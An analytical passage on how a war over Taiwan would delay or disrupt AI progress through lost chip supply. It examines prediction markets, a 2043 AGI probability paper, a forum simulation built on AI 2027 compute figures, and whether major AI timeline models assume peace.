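Even if the 20-month estimate is right, it would mean a 20-month delay in AI only if no AI chips came from anywhere during that time, methods did not improve, and production then resumed at full volume and grew as before. Some chips would almost certainly come from outside Taiwan, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, both of which would shorten the delay. But a rival that had just mastered the process might need years more to build enough fabs, which would lengthen it. The delay could therefore be shorter or longer than 20 months.

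The author expects that in a shooting war, one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. China might acquire some of TSMC's technology by taking the island, but it would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate, so the main effect would be that everyone lost access to Taiwan's production. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make. China's own fabs would probably keep running unless someone bombed them, but they are less advanced, and China would almost certainly lose access to American chips. The author therefore thinks the United States might keep a good part of its lead in compute, but is quite unsure.

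The author thinks a blockade could end in a negotiated settlement, which might leave the fabs intact and make the disruption much smaller. If the US government did not yet take AGI seriously, it might see wider Chinese access to chips as a small concession, or as a new market for American companies. The pause might then last only as long as the blockade, and Chinese developers could end up with more compute than they would have had without the crisis.

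The war could also disrupt chip production outside Taiwan. China might disable American fabs with cyberattacks, and the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. The author is not sure that anyone would still be making chips after that, in which case America's larger stock of chips might decide who was ahead. If leaders on either side took AGI seriously during the war, the author expects attacks on data centres, secret government AI projects and little room for safety research. Enough sabotage could delay AGI significantly. Attacks on data centres would shrink the stock of compute rather than just stop it growing, so a forecast based only on lost chip production would miss the worst of these cases.

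In the comments, a reader applied the idea to the scenario in *AI 2027*. The reader argued that if China invaded in January 2027, the leading American company could no longer reach an automated coder by increasing its compute tenfold. The reader expected the US government to merge the American AI companies, but thought the merged company would still reach the scenario's later stages much later than it would have without an invasion. A merger would let one developer use chips that several companies had owned, so the leader's compute could rise even without new chips. That would work only once, but it might make up for part of a short pause.

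### Could a war speed AI up?

Nearly everyone in these discussions assumed that a war would slow AI. To test the assumption, someone on Manifold opened a market called *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* They asked whether the disruption of the chip industry would outweigh the boost from a huge increase in military research. In December 2025 the market gave an 18 per cent chance that a war would shorten timelines.

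If there is no war, the market resolves "N/A" and Manifold cancels the bets, so the 18 per cent is conditional on a war. If the war starts before Metaculus has resolved its question on the date of artificial general intelligence, the market's creator will use that question to decide the result. Otherwise the creator will look for another measure of AI timelines. They say they are open to changing these criteria.

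It is unclear from the rule how the creator would use the Metaculus question. The creator could compare the forecasters' median date just before the war with the median just after. The change would then depend on how surprising the war was. Suppose forecasters all agree that a war would delay AGI by two years, and in the week before it starts they think it is 80 per cent likely. Their average date already includes 1.6 years of the delay, so the outbreak adds only 0.4 years, or about five months. An impressive new AI model released in the same week could bring the date forward by more than that.

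Forecasters could also take the outbreak of war as a sign that an American company was close to AGI. They might then move their AGI dates earlier, and the market would resolve "yes" even if the war itself had delayed AGI.

Another way would be to wait for AGI and compare its arrival date with the forecast from before the war. This avoids the problem of surprise but depends on the forecast having been right. Suppose the median forecast before the war was 2035, AGI would have arrived in 2031 without the war, and the war delayed it to 2033. AGI would then arrive two years earlier than forecast, so the market's answer would be that the war had shortened timelines, when it had actually lengthened them. A commenter on the market pointed out that nobody can observe the world in which the war did not happen.

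The price also doesn't measure the size of a delay. Someone who expects a war to set AI back by a month and someone who expects it to set AI back by 15 years would both bet on "no". The question doesn't define "war" either, though a short blockade and a regional war might have very different effects. The market has only 15 traders, so its price is weak evidence of what informed people think.

The commenters' reasons are more useful than the price. One thought that a war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the disruption to chip supplies, and another understood that it would be cataclysmic for the fabs. The first also noted that the expectation of an invasion was already encouraging drone innovation. If governments spend more on military AI because they fear a war, some of the boost to AI will come before any fighting, and even if China never attacks. Comparing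 forecasts from just before and just after the outbreak would miss that part of the boost.

Money and urgency could speed up research into better methods, or move existing chips from commercial services to AI development, but they could not quickly replace Taiwan's fabs. A war would bring the milestone forward only if those gains outweighed the lost chips, which is most plausible if the conflict is brief and leaves the fabs standing.

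The figures in the table below measure different things, so they can't be averaged. Only the EA Forum comment gives a figure for how long AI itself would be delayed.

| Discussion | Conflict assumed | Effect on AI | Size given | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider, Breckenfeld and Khan, 2022 | War or embargo that ends Taiwan's chip production | Companies have only the chips they already own | Output at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years | Any AI date |
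| Open questions after Yadav and Reason, 2023 | Invasion | China takes over the fabs, or they stop working | None | An estimate for either outcome |
| Toews, 2023 | Conflict between China and Taiwan | The only reliable source of the best AI chips is lost | None | How long the loss would last |
| EA Forum comment, about 2025 | Invasion that destroys the fabs | Fewer chips | A couple of years | Reasons for the figure |
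| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | Conflict with economic warfare | American AI bubble bursts | None | Effect on the date |
| *Taiwan war timelines*, about January 2026 | Anything from a blockade to a wider war | Less compute, and possibly sabotage | 20 months for rivals to catch TSMC, or the 15 years above | Conversion into an AI delay |
| *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, price from December 2025 | Any war between China and Taiwan | Chip disruption against military research | 18% chance that timelines shorten | Length of any change, and a way to isolate the war's effect |

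## Which forecasts have calculated the effect, and do the calculations hold up?

Two forecasts include a war over Taiwan in an explicit calculation. The first, from 2023, estimates how likely a demanding form of AGI is to arrive by 2043 and treats war as one of several things that could delay it. The second, from 2025, simulates a race between an American and a Chinese AI company after an invasion. Neither estimates how many years a war would delay AI, though a delay can be calculated from the second.

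### War as one step out of ten

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to mean under $25 an hour, and that is in use on a large scale. The contest's judges had given this a 10 to 45 per cent chance of happening by 2043.

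The paper lists ten things that would have to go right. Each has a probability that assumes the earlier ones have gone right, and the forecast is the product:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first five numbers cover algorithms, fast learning, running costs, robots, and the production of chips and electricity. The other five are the chances that AGI arrives by the deadline despite regulation, warnings from early AGIs, war, pandemics and economic depression, in that order. The second 0.7 is the number for war. It comes from a 40 per cent chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year, since 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7.

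The risk of war has little effect on the final forecast. Dividing by 0.7 to remove that risk raises the forecast from 0.4 per cent to 0.57 per cent, and removing all five possible derailments raises it only to about 1.1 per cent. The forecast is therefore low almost entirely because of the technical steps, and someone could reject it and still accept the estimate for war.

The same factor would lower an optimist's forecast by many more percentage points. A forecaster who gave transformative AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2043 without a war would have to lower it to 35 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made a forecast for 2100, with a war factor of 0.9 and an overall chance of 41 per cent. Without the war factor, that chance would be about 45 per cent, so the factor lowers it by four points, compared with less than a fifth of a point in their 2043 forecast.

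### How good are the 40 and the 75 per cent?

Both authors say they are not experts on war, and they took the 40 per cent largely from other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median 14 per cent chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the risk stays constant, this becomes 26 per cent in ten years and 36 per cent in fifteen. The authors also considered polls of international relations scholars, which they thought might imply as much as 71 per cent in fifteen years. They leaned towards about 30 per cent for Taiwan and 10 per cent for a global war, influenced by the relative peace of their own lifetimes.

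They then raised the total to 40 per cent because they expect AI progress to make war more likely, partly by threatening the exports of countries that fall behind. They call this adjustment substantial, but it is fairly small. If the two risks are independent, 30 and 10 per cent already combine to 37 per cent, so the adjustment adds three points. If every global war began over Taiwan, they would combine to 30 per cent, and the adjustment would add ten points.

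The 40 per cent chance of war is not alarmist, even though it comes from a paper with an extreme conclusion. Spread over about 19 years, it is less than 3 per cent a year, while the more recent Metaculus forecasts imply about 5 per cent a year for an invasion alone. If that higher rate held until 2042, the chance of war would be about 61 per cent and the war factor would fall from 0.7 to 0.54.

The 75 per cent is harder to check because it depends on two unknowns, the length of the delay and the date on which AGI would otherwise have arrived. The paper gives the delay only as "years" or "many years". It says that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will more likely than not arrive in the last five years of that period. If the possible arrival dates were spread evenly over those five years and the war had started earlier, a delay of 3.75 years would push three quarters of them past 2043.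 If the dates were spread evenly over the last ten years, the delay would have to be 7.5 years.

The EA Forum commenter who saw Samsung as a near-substitute for TSMC was objecting to this paper. The authors replied that they had never thought AGI impossible without TSMC, but expected that losing TSMC would delay it by "a handful of years". They argued that Nvidia would first have to win capacity at Samsung, which has contracts with other customers, and then adapt its designs to Samsung's process. Nvidia would then need new masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern), face a period of poor yields, and have to wait for enough fabs to be built to replace TSMC's volume. Investors might also hold back until they knew whether the conflict would spread.

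This is a good answer to the claim that Samsung could simply step in, though part of it is out of date. In 2023 the authors doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple for scarce capacity. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at 70 to 75 per cent, which suggests that AI companies could now pay a great deal to keep getting chips. The authors also worried that by the 2030s Nvidia might already be using most of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's. Money would not solve that problem, because there would be nowhere left to move production.

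In the same exchange, the authors said that a delay of a few years might have a 50–50 chance of pushing AGI past 2043. That is lower than the paper's 75 per cent, although the paper's figure also covers nuclear war. Using 50 per cent instead would make the war factor 0.8 and the final forecast 0.46 per cent.

The paper also counts it as a delay if TSMC's fabs keep running but supply Chinese developers, although transformative AGI built in China would still meet the paper's definition.

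A war might even raise the chance of transformative AGI by the deadline. Governments at war could pay for fabs and power stations that private investors would not, and they might drop regulations that slowed AI down. The paper's calculation cannot include such a gain, because its "avoid derailment" step can only lower the result. But the gain would have to be large to offset the harm. On the paper's numbers, regulation and war together multiply the forecast by 0.49. If a war removed every regulatory obstacle and changed nothing else, the multiplier would rise to 0.52. Even then, AGI's chance of meeting the deadline despite the war would have to rise from 25 to 70 per cent for the war to do no net damage.

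Another critic on the EA Forum objected that the whole method requires too many separate successes, when a very good result in one area could make up for a poor one in another. For example, efficient algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed. The authors replied that their probabilities are conditional and already allow for such links. This dispute matters a lot for the 0.4 per cent estimate but very little for the war factor.

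The war factor depends much more on the deadline. If transformative AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a war would have to delay it by more than twelve years to push it past 2042. The paper acknowledges this and advises anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to reduce its derailment figures substantially. Its 0.7 therefore can't simply be applied to today's shorter timelines.

### A simulated race after an invasion

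The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* examines whether the United States would still be able to slow down for safety if Taiwan's fabs were gone. It uses the compute figures from *AI 2027*, whose two main companies are the fictional OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

In May 2025, OpenBrain's chips perform 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent's perform 7.2 × 10²⁵. OpenBrain's compute then grows about 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold. After an invasion, according to the text, the only new chips in both countries are made domestically, and these amount to a tenth or less of the old world market. The American share of that market falls from over 90 per cent to between 5 and 7.5 per cent, so the supply of new chips falls by a factor of 12 to 18. OpenBrain's existing chips keep working. The US government may also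 give it its American rivals' chips, which would multiply its compute by 2.5.

With a merger at the moment of the invasion, OpenBrain's compute after t years is

C(t) = 2.5 × C₀ × [g^s + (g^t − g^s) / N]

Here C₀ is its compute in May 2025, g is the yearly growth factor of 3.375, s is the time of the invasion in years, and N is the factor by which supply is cut. The first term in the brackets is the stock on the day of the invasion. The second is everything added since, divided by N.

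The post then needs a rule for turning compute into progress, and it tries two. In the first, AI capability k grows at a rate proportional to the square root of compute:

k′(t) = √C(t) × f(k(t))

The function f allows progress to speed up or slow down as AI becomes more capable. Dividing both sides by f and adding up over time shows that, for any f, a company reaches a given level of capability when its running total of √C reaches a fixed amount. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed, so a shortage slows progress less than proportionally. The second rule replaces √C with C. The author thinks it fits the period after AI systems have taken over the research, because the amount of work they can do is proportional to the compute that runs them.

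The case for the square-root rule is weak. The post takes it from a passage in *AI 2027* that attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. That passage is about growth in compute, while the rule uses the amount a company has. If half of progress comes from adding chips, a company that can't add any loses that half straight away, but under the square-root rule it would keep progressing at the same speed.

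### What the simulation found

The author modeled invasions in March and November 2026. No invasion happened in March, and as of early October 2026, November was still a month away.

Under the square-root rule, the author expects the United States to keep its lead despite an invasion if China does not steal OpenBrain's model. If China steals it in January 2027, the period of American leadership shrinks to three months with a March invasion and eight months with a November one. Under the proportional rule, with a November invasion and a merger, the two companies draw level after 41 months, at about 3 × 10²⁹ total operations. The author dates this to December 2028, though 41 months after May 2025 is October 2028. Without the merger, they draw level after 33 months, at about 10²⁹ operations. With a March invasion and a merger, it takes 37 months. The author concludes that an invasion would make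 it very hard for the United States to slow down and stay ahead.

All the results under the proportional rule are dates on which DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain, not dates of AI milestones. The earlier invasion therefore gives the earlier date, because OpenBrain has fewer chips when its supply collapses and DeepCent needs less time to match it. A reader who mistook the 41 months for the time until advanced AI arrives would conclude that an invasion in March brings it sooner than one in November.

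The same equations can give arrival dates, because the code also sets fixed targets of a total of 10²⁹ operations under the proportional rule and 2 × 10¹⁵ under the square-root rule. The post doesn't explain these numbers. Without an invasion, OpenBrain would reach the first target in October 2027 and the second in February 2028, close to the dates when AI speeds up research about 150-fold in the two endings of *AI 2027*. The table shows when OpenBrain would reach them with the code's 18-fold cut.

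| Invasion | American laboratories merge | Target reached, proportional rule | Target reached, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | October 2027 | February 2028 |
| November 2026 | Yes | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| November 2026 | No | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| March 2026 | Yes | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| March 2026 | No | March 2029 | February 2029 |

With no merger, a November invasion delays OpenBrain by five or six months and a March invasion delays it by 12 to 17 months. Most of the difference comes from the eight extra months of chip deliveries before a November invasion, during which OpenBrain's compute more than doubles. Today's forecasts put comparable milestones later than *AI 2027* did, so a shortage would have more time to slow AI progress.

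If the laboratories merge, a November invasion brings the target forward by two to four months. This is correct on the post's assumptions, but the speedup comes from pooling the chips, not from losing Taiwan. If the laboratories merged in November 2026 without a war, OpenBrain would reach the proportional target in May 2027, a month earlier than with both the merger and the invasion. The 2.5-fold gain is therefore an effect of the war only to the extent that the war makes a merger more likely.

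### Only one side loses its chips

According to the text, an invasion would force both countries to use only domestic chips, but the code divides only OpenBrain's supply by N. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year after an invasion, and the post's formula for DeepCent has no cut either.

The model leaves China's chip supply untouched, and this omission largely determines who wins. After a November invasion, with OpenBrain merged, DeepCent's monthly compute overtakes OpenBrain's in December 2027. If DeepCent's new supply also fell 18-fold, it would not overtake until early 2031, about when the two draw level in the post's forecast without a war. China makes some AI chips of its own and might lose a smaller share of its supply than the United States, so the true date could lie between these two. But the model can't support the conclusion that an invasion would make the United States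 lose its lead.

It also hides most of the delay. A timeline usually gives the date when anyone first reaches a milestone. Without the theft, the simulated DeepCent reaches the target in February 2028 under the proportional rule and in June 2028 under the square-root rule, four months after the no-invasion date in each case. So the simulated war can't delay the first arrival by more than four months, however badly OpenBrain does. If DeepCent suffered the same cut, the longer delays in the table would apply to the first arrival too.

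The reported dates also don't quite match the printed programs. The printed program includes the theft, but the 41-month result for November appears only when the theft is left out. With the theft, DeepCent would catch up about two months earlier. This mismatch matters far less than the missing cut to China's supply.

The simulation also assumes that no chip fails or becomes too old to be worth running. This normally makes little difference, because new chips greatly outnumber those lost. After an 18-fold cut, however, new deliveries would add only 13 per cent to OpenBrain's compute in the first year, not counting any merger. If the company lost 13 per cent of its chips that year, its compute would not grow.

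The calculation assumes that supply falls on the day of the invasion and then immediately resumes growing 3.4-fold a year from the lower level, with no time needed to build fabs. American deliveries fall about 18-fold, so they return to their pre-invasion volume after about 29 months (3.375 raised to the power 2.4 is roughly 18). For the same reason, the delay to OpenBrain can never exceed about 29 months, however distant the milestone. That limit follows from the assumption about recovery and is not a finding. The delay could be much longer if the surviving producers took two years to expand at all, or shorter if they had spare capacity or could quickly switch production from phones to AI.

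The simulation is the more useful of the two calculations as a starting point for estimating a delay, because its assumptions are explicit and easy to change. But its results are unreliable, and correcting how it treats China changes both the length of the delay and the likely winner.

### Are there any newer calculations?

As of October 2026, nobody, including forecasting platforms and research institutes, seems to have published a newer forecast that gives a date for advanced AI assuming a war over Taiwan. Several forecasts come close, but each leaves out either the war or the date.

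Metaculus has conditional questions, which are the right format for this forecast. *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (2023) pairs an invasion by 2030 with the ratio of significant American machine-learning systems to Chinese ones, and shows a median ratio of about 3.1. That ratio measures which country leads, and the question has closed to new forecasts. *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* covers the date of AI, but its condition is whether China has a frontier AI laboratory before 2026. A question about that date, conditional on an invasion of Taiwan by 2030, would give almost exactly the missing forecast.

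Metaculus users seem to think a war would affect when general AI arrives. A 2025 list of Metaculus questions shows a Chinese war on Taiwan as a key factor for the arrival of weakly general AI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves a February 2026 copy of the site's question on general AI, in which a war has 83 votes, more than any other factor shown. The labels for whether each factor brings AI earlier or later are probably reversed, since war, strong regulation and a loss of funding are marked "Earlier" and reliable AI agents are marked "later". The votes don't show by how many months or years users expect a war to shift the date.

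On Manifold, *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030* asks how much more or less computing power a dollar will buy ten years after an invasion than just before it. Traders gave a 19 per cent chance that it would buy less, and their median was between two and four times as much. If, for illustration, the figure would otherwise double every two and a half years, it would rise 16-fold in a decade, so a fourfold rise would mean losing five years of improvement in chip prices. The market has only five traders and no matching forecast for a world without an invasion. *Long list of AI questions*, on the EA Forum, proposes a better version, which asks how much less computing power a dollar would buy one, two, five and ten years after an invasion than it would have bought without one.

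Other studies estimate how a war would affect economic output or catastrophic risk, rather than AI timelines. Insurance Journal (2026) reports estimates that a war would reduce first-year output by 11 per cent in China, 6.6 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in South Korea. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger estimate that an invasion would add 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, with AI and biological risks together contributing 0.6 points. Lower output could reduce investment in AI, and a higher risk from AI might reflect a closer race, but neither estimate implies a particular arrival date for advanced AI.

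The closest analysis from a research institute concerns a different war. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined how a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would affect AI through the supply of energy and helium to fabs, power for data centres, and investment from the Gulf. It expected little effect on chip production, mainly because TSMC spends less than 3 per cent of its revenue on electricity and could pay far more for it. Paying more would help less in a blockade of Taiwan, since fuel might not arrive at any price. Epoch AI did not estimate how its findings would change AI timelines, and it warned that a wider regional war could change its conclusions in ways it had not modelled.

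## Do the main AI timeline models allow for a war?

No published forecast gives a date for advanced AI if there is a war, so the next best option is to adjust an ordinary forecast. Readers can do this only if the forecast's date depends on the supply of compute and they know whether it already includes some chance of war. Few of the well-known forecasts meet both conditions.

### A model with an input for chips

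The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed public model. It starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The forecasters guess what time horizon an automated coder would have and estimate how much effective compute reaching it would take. They then project the leading company's effective compute from its chips, its researchers and the help its own AI gives them. The forecast date for the automated coder is when this projection reaches the required amount.

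In the projection, chips are used both to train larger systems and to run the experiments through which researchers find better methods. If a war cut off new chips, the company would take longer to meet the same requirement, so the projected date would be later. The forecasters already allow for a milder slowdown, since they think there is a significant chance that growth will soon slow because of limits on chip production, investment or energy. Slower projected growth in compute and staff made their forecast for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, about a year later than in their April 2025 model. Counting experiments as a use of compute added about another year.

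A war that began after the coder arrived could also matter. In the model's median case, AI's improving research judgement is not enough by itself to make progress accelerate. In some runs, progress fizzles out and reaching ASI requires more compute.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, which lets the group predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The calculation is the same whether a treaty or a blockade causes the chip shortage, so the model could represent a war if someone supplied an estimate of the chips lost. A recession or power cuts would need separate adjustments.

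That estimate would have to start from a forecast of supply without a war, such as the one Dean (2025) made for *AI 2027* in *Compute Forecast*. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Chips would improve 1.35-fold a year, and production volume would grow 1.65-fold. Dean based the volume mainly on figures for TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and expected similar trends in the rest of the market. That assumption would not hold in a war over Taiwan, because TSMC's output could collapse while Samsung and Intel expanded theirs.

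In Dean's forecast, manufacturers make 60 million of the 100 million in 2027. If they stopped at the start of that year, the stock would stay at 40 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates each region's share of AI compute, draws heavily on Dean, so its agreement with Dean is not independent evidence that supply will keep growing.

### What "technically feasible" leaves out

Until August 2026, readers could not tell whether the AI Futures Project's forecast dates included the chance of war. The project then acknowledged that it had not been clear. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about these, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The forecasts are now conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible".

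The dates are best read as assuming no war. The group's example of what this condition excludes is government intervention to slow AI down, and it doesn't mention war there or among the adjustments it describes. The group wanted to avoid judging how likely various slowdowns are. Someone could still argue that the condition allows for a war, since slower progress might be the fastest that was technically feasible once Taiwan's fabs were gone.

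The forecasters already adjust the model's results out of general caution, but a war needs a separate adjustment. In December 2025, Lifland put his median for the automated coder at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes or underestimate how hard it is to get enough data. In August 2026, his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of a coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, partly for unknown unknowns. Nearly all the reasons they give concern whether the model describes AI research correctly, and a war could delay the coder even if it does.

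The new condition could also make forecasts earlier without any new evidence about AI, because a forecaster who had been allowing for slowdowns would stop doing so. The August dates were slightly earlier than the previous ones, but the group had given such slowdowns little thought before, so the new condition probably explains little of the change.

### Trends that assume peace

METR made a simpler forecast by extending the trend in its time horizon, assuming exponential growth over calendar time. The calculation doesn't use compute as an input, so it can't show the effect of a cut in the compute supply. Anyone who wants to include a war has to decide how much it would slow the trend.

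METR's time-horizon trend still depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, although the model rules out AI that keeps accelerating its own progress without more chips. If they are right, METR's trend partly reflects steady chip deliveries, and extending it assumes that those deliveries will continue. The period included a worldwide chip shortage, so the trend has continued through some disruption, but nothing comparable to losing Taiwan's fabs.

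The August update from the AI Futures Project includes another trend of this kind, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

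If a war began after ten months and lengthened the doubling time to ten months, the remaining 2.25 doublings would take about 22 months instead of 11, and the coder would arrive 11 months late. But that delay comes entirely from the assumed slowdown. The full AI Futures model uses similar uplift estimates to calculate how much effective compute the coder needs, so in that model a cut in chips can affect the date.

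According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI recommends this rate as a baseline for future growth, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Anyone who uses the rate without that caveat is also assuming peace.

Epoch AI has also investigated whether AI scaling can continue through 2030, which its *Making sense of AI* lists among its work on what constrains progress. A conclusion that developers could keep scaling until 2030 in normal conditions is not a forecast that they will, so a war that stopped them in 2028 would not make it wrong.

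Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* is older but easier to adapt. It combines an estimate of the compute that transformative AI would need with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the cost and availability of compute. Users could represent a war by lowering the inputs for investment and chip supply. Whether its forecast date for transformative AI allows for a war therefore depends on the inputs the user chose.

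### What did the forecasters have in mind?

Surveys have no inputs that a reader could change to account for a war. Readers also can't tell from a respondent's date for AGI how much thought, if any, the respondent gave to Taiwan.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* offers a rare comparison between a model's results and the views of the people who forecast some of its inputs. It puts forecasts from the XPT, an earlier forecasting tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, into Epoch AI's model for inputs including growth in spending. The resulting dates for transformative AI were earlier than the participants' own overall timelines. The participants may have been allowing for wars and other setbacks, or they may have doubted the model.

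In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's current expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median forecast gave an 80 per cent chance. Together, the two forecasts imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The assumption excludes any war that would prevent AGI for the rest of the century, but not one that would delay it by a few years.

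The wording of a survey can also change its forecasts by more than any plausible allowance for war. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These milestones are similar, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart, so a few years' delay from a war could not be detected in the answers.

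Metaculus questions resolve on what actually happens, so users who ignore a real risk of delay from war should expect worse scores. Users also voted war a major factor in the site's question on general AI. The published dates should therefore include some chance of war, but they do not show how large a chance. Some users may have based their forecasts on models that leave war out.

| Forecast | Where compute growth enters | Can a user cut the supply? | Do the published dates include war? |
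|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures model, since August 2026 | As an input for the leading company | Yes | No, by design |
| METR trend | Only through past data | No, except by changing the slope | No, because the trend assumes peace |
| Epoch AI's compute trend | It is what the trend measures | No, except by changing the slope | No, bottlenecks are left to the reader |
| Epoch AI's interactive model | Through investment and availability | Yes | Depends on the inputs |
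| Forecasting Research Institute panel | In each respondent's judgement | No | Unknown |
| Metaculus questions | In each user's judgement | No | Probably, but by an unknown amount |

### Why the dates can't be compared directly

Suppose two forecasters each publish a 60 per cent chance that a milestone arrives by 2035. The first leaves war out, while the second includes a 25 per cent chance of war and gives the milestone a 30 per cent chance if there is one. The second forecaster must then put the chance without a war at 70 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. The two therefore disagree by ten percentage points about AI in peacetime, although their published numbers match. The first forecaster's overall forecast would fall to 52.5 per cent if they accepted the second's figures for war.

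The same problem affects averages. Averaging the AI Futures and Metaculus medians gives a date that partly accounts for the chance of war, but there is no way to know how much. Adding a delay for war would then count some of that risk twice. The two forecasts are also for different milestones, an automated coder for the AI Futures Project and a general AI system for Metaculus.

Forecasters can also leave war out of their dates in two ways. They can remove war from the model and ask when AI would then arrive, or they can consider only the futures in which no war comes before AI. The second approach favours early dates, as in the earlier example where AGI arrives in either 2029 or 2037. The AI Futures condition is closer to the first.

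### How scenarios handle Taiwan

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, so it has to either include a war or leave it out. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade only because of the American lead in compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites another scenario, in which a 2034 blockade is also about AI. Neither scenario covers a war that starts for other reasons.

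*AI 2027* leaves out such a war, but its writers may still have thought one possible. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed that many of the scenario's details were individually unlikely, though the team had tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points. A story built this way will usually leave out any event with a probability well below one half. With ten independent shocks, each with a 10 per cent chance, the most likely single story would contain none of them, yet the chance of at least one would be 65 per cent. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, where players act out how events might unfold, Taiwan is sometimes invaded.

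In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in 2026 and makes acquiring compute a priority. The AI Futures Project, which notes that it is not expert on China, thought in August that this had probably not happened yet. China's motive for attacking Taiwan in the scenario may therefore be developing more slowly than the authors expected, but this is little evidence about the risk of a war over independence or an accidental clash.

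The world still seems to depend on Taiwan late in the scenario. When the authors answered questions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader found it strange that AI would transform robotics and weapons in 2028 while chips still came essentially from Taiwan, made with Dutch machines. If the reader described the scenario correctly, a war could disrupt it even after AI had taken over much of the research.

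In the AI Futures Project's newest scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, not a war, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the delay is not an estimate of what a war would do.

### Should forecasters leave wars out?

Modelers have good reasons to leave out war. Specialists in AI may know little about Chinese politics, and readers who disagree about the risk of war can still use a separate estimate of AI progress. Modelers who included war would also have to justify leaving out pandemics, financial crises and other shocks, each with its own uncertain probability and effect. The AI Futures Project argues that a forecast that assumes maximum speed is more informative than one that tries to weigh different levels of slowdown.

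Another argument for leaving events out of a forecast is that officials may use it to choose policies. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, openly leaves out any policy intervention by the British government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. A scenario that already assumed the government's response would be less useful for choosing one. This justifies leaving out deliberate slowdowns, but it is a weaker reason to leave out war, because a government can choose whether to regulate AI but faces the risk of a war over Taiwan either way.

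*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts such omissions, but argues that forecasters should state them and ideally estimate the chance of a shock where it is significant. It reports seeing little of either in AI forecasting, and notes that even the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts, which go beyond the model, did not mention a conflict.

The August 2026 clarification partly answers the complaint by stating a condition, but it doesn't mention war or estimate the chance that the condition will fail. That chance may not be small. Even if the risk of invasion is only 5 per cent a year, there is about a one in six chance that a war would come before a milestone 3.5 years away. AI forecasters could include this risk without becoming experts on China, by taking a probability from Metaculus, citing it, and letting readers substitute their own.

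## How much AI computing power would be lost, and for how long?

If a war started in 2027, the world outside China would at first lose nearly all its supply of new AI chips. American factories now make some of the processors, but TSMC still packages them in Taiwan. After a short blockade, deliveries could recover within months. If Taiwan lost its fabs and their engineers, a full recovery would more likely take four to six years.

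AI companies have no spare supply of chips. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, chip production now limits how fast they can add compute, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

### What Taiwan makes

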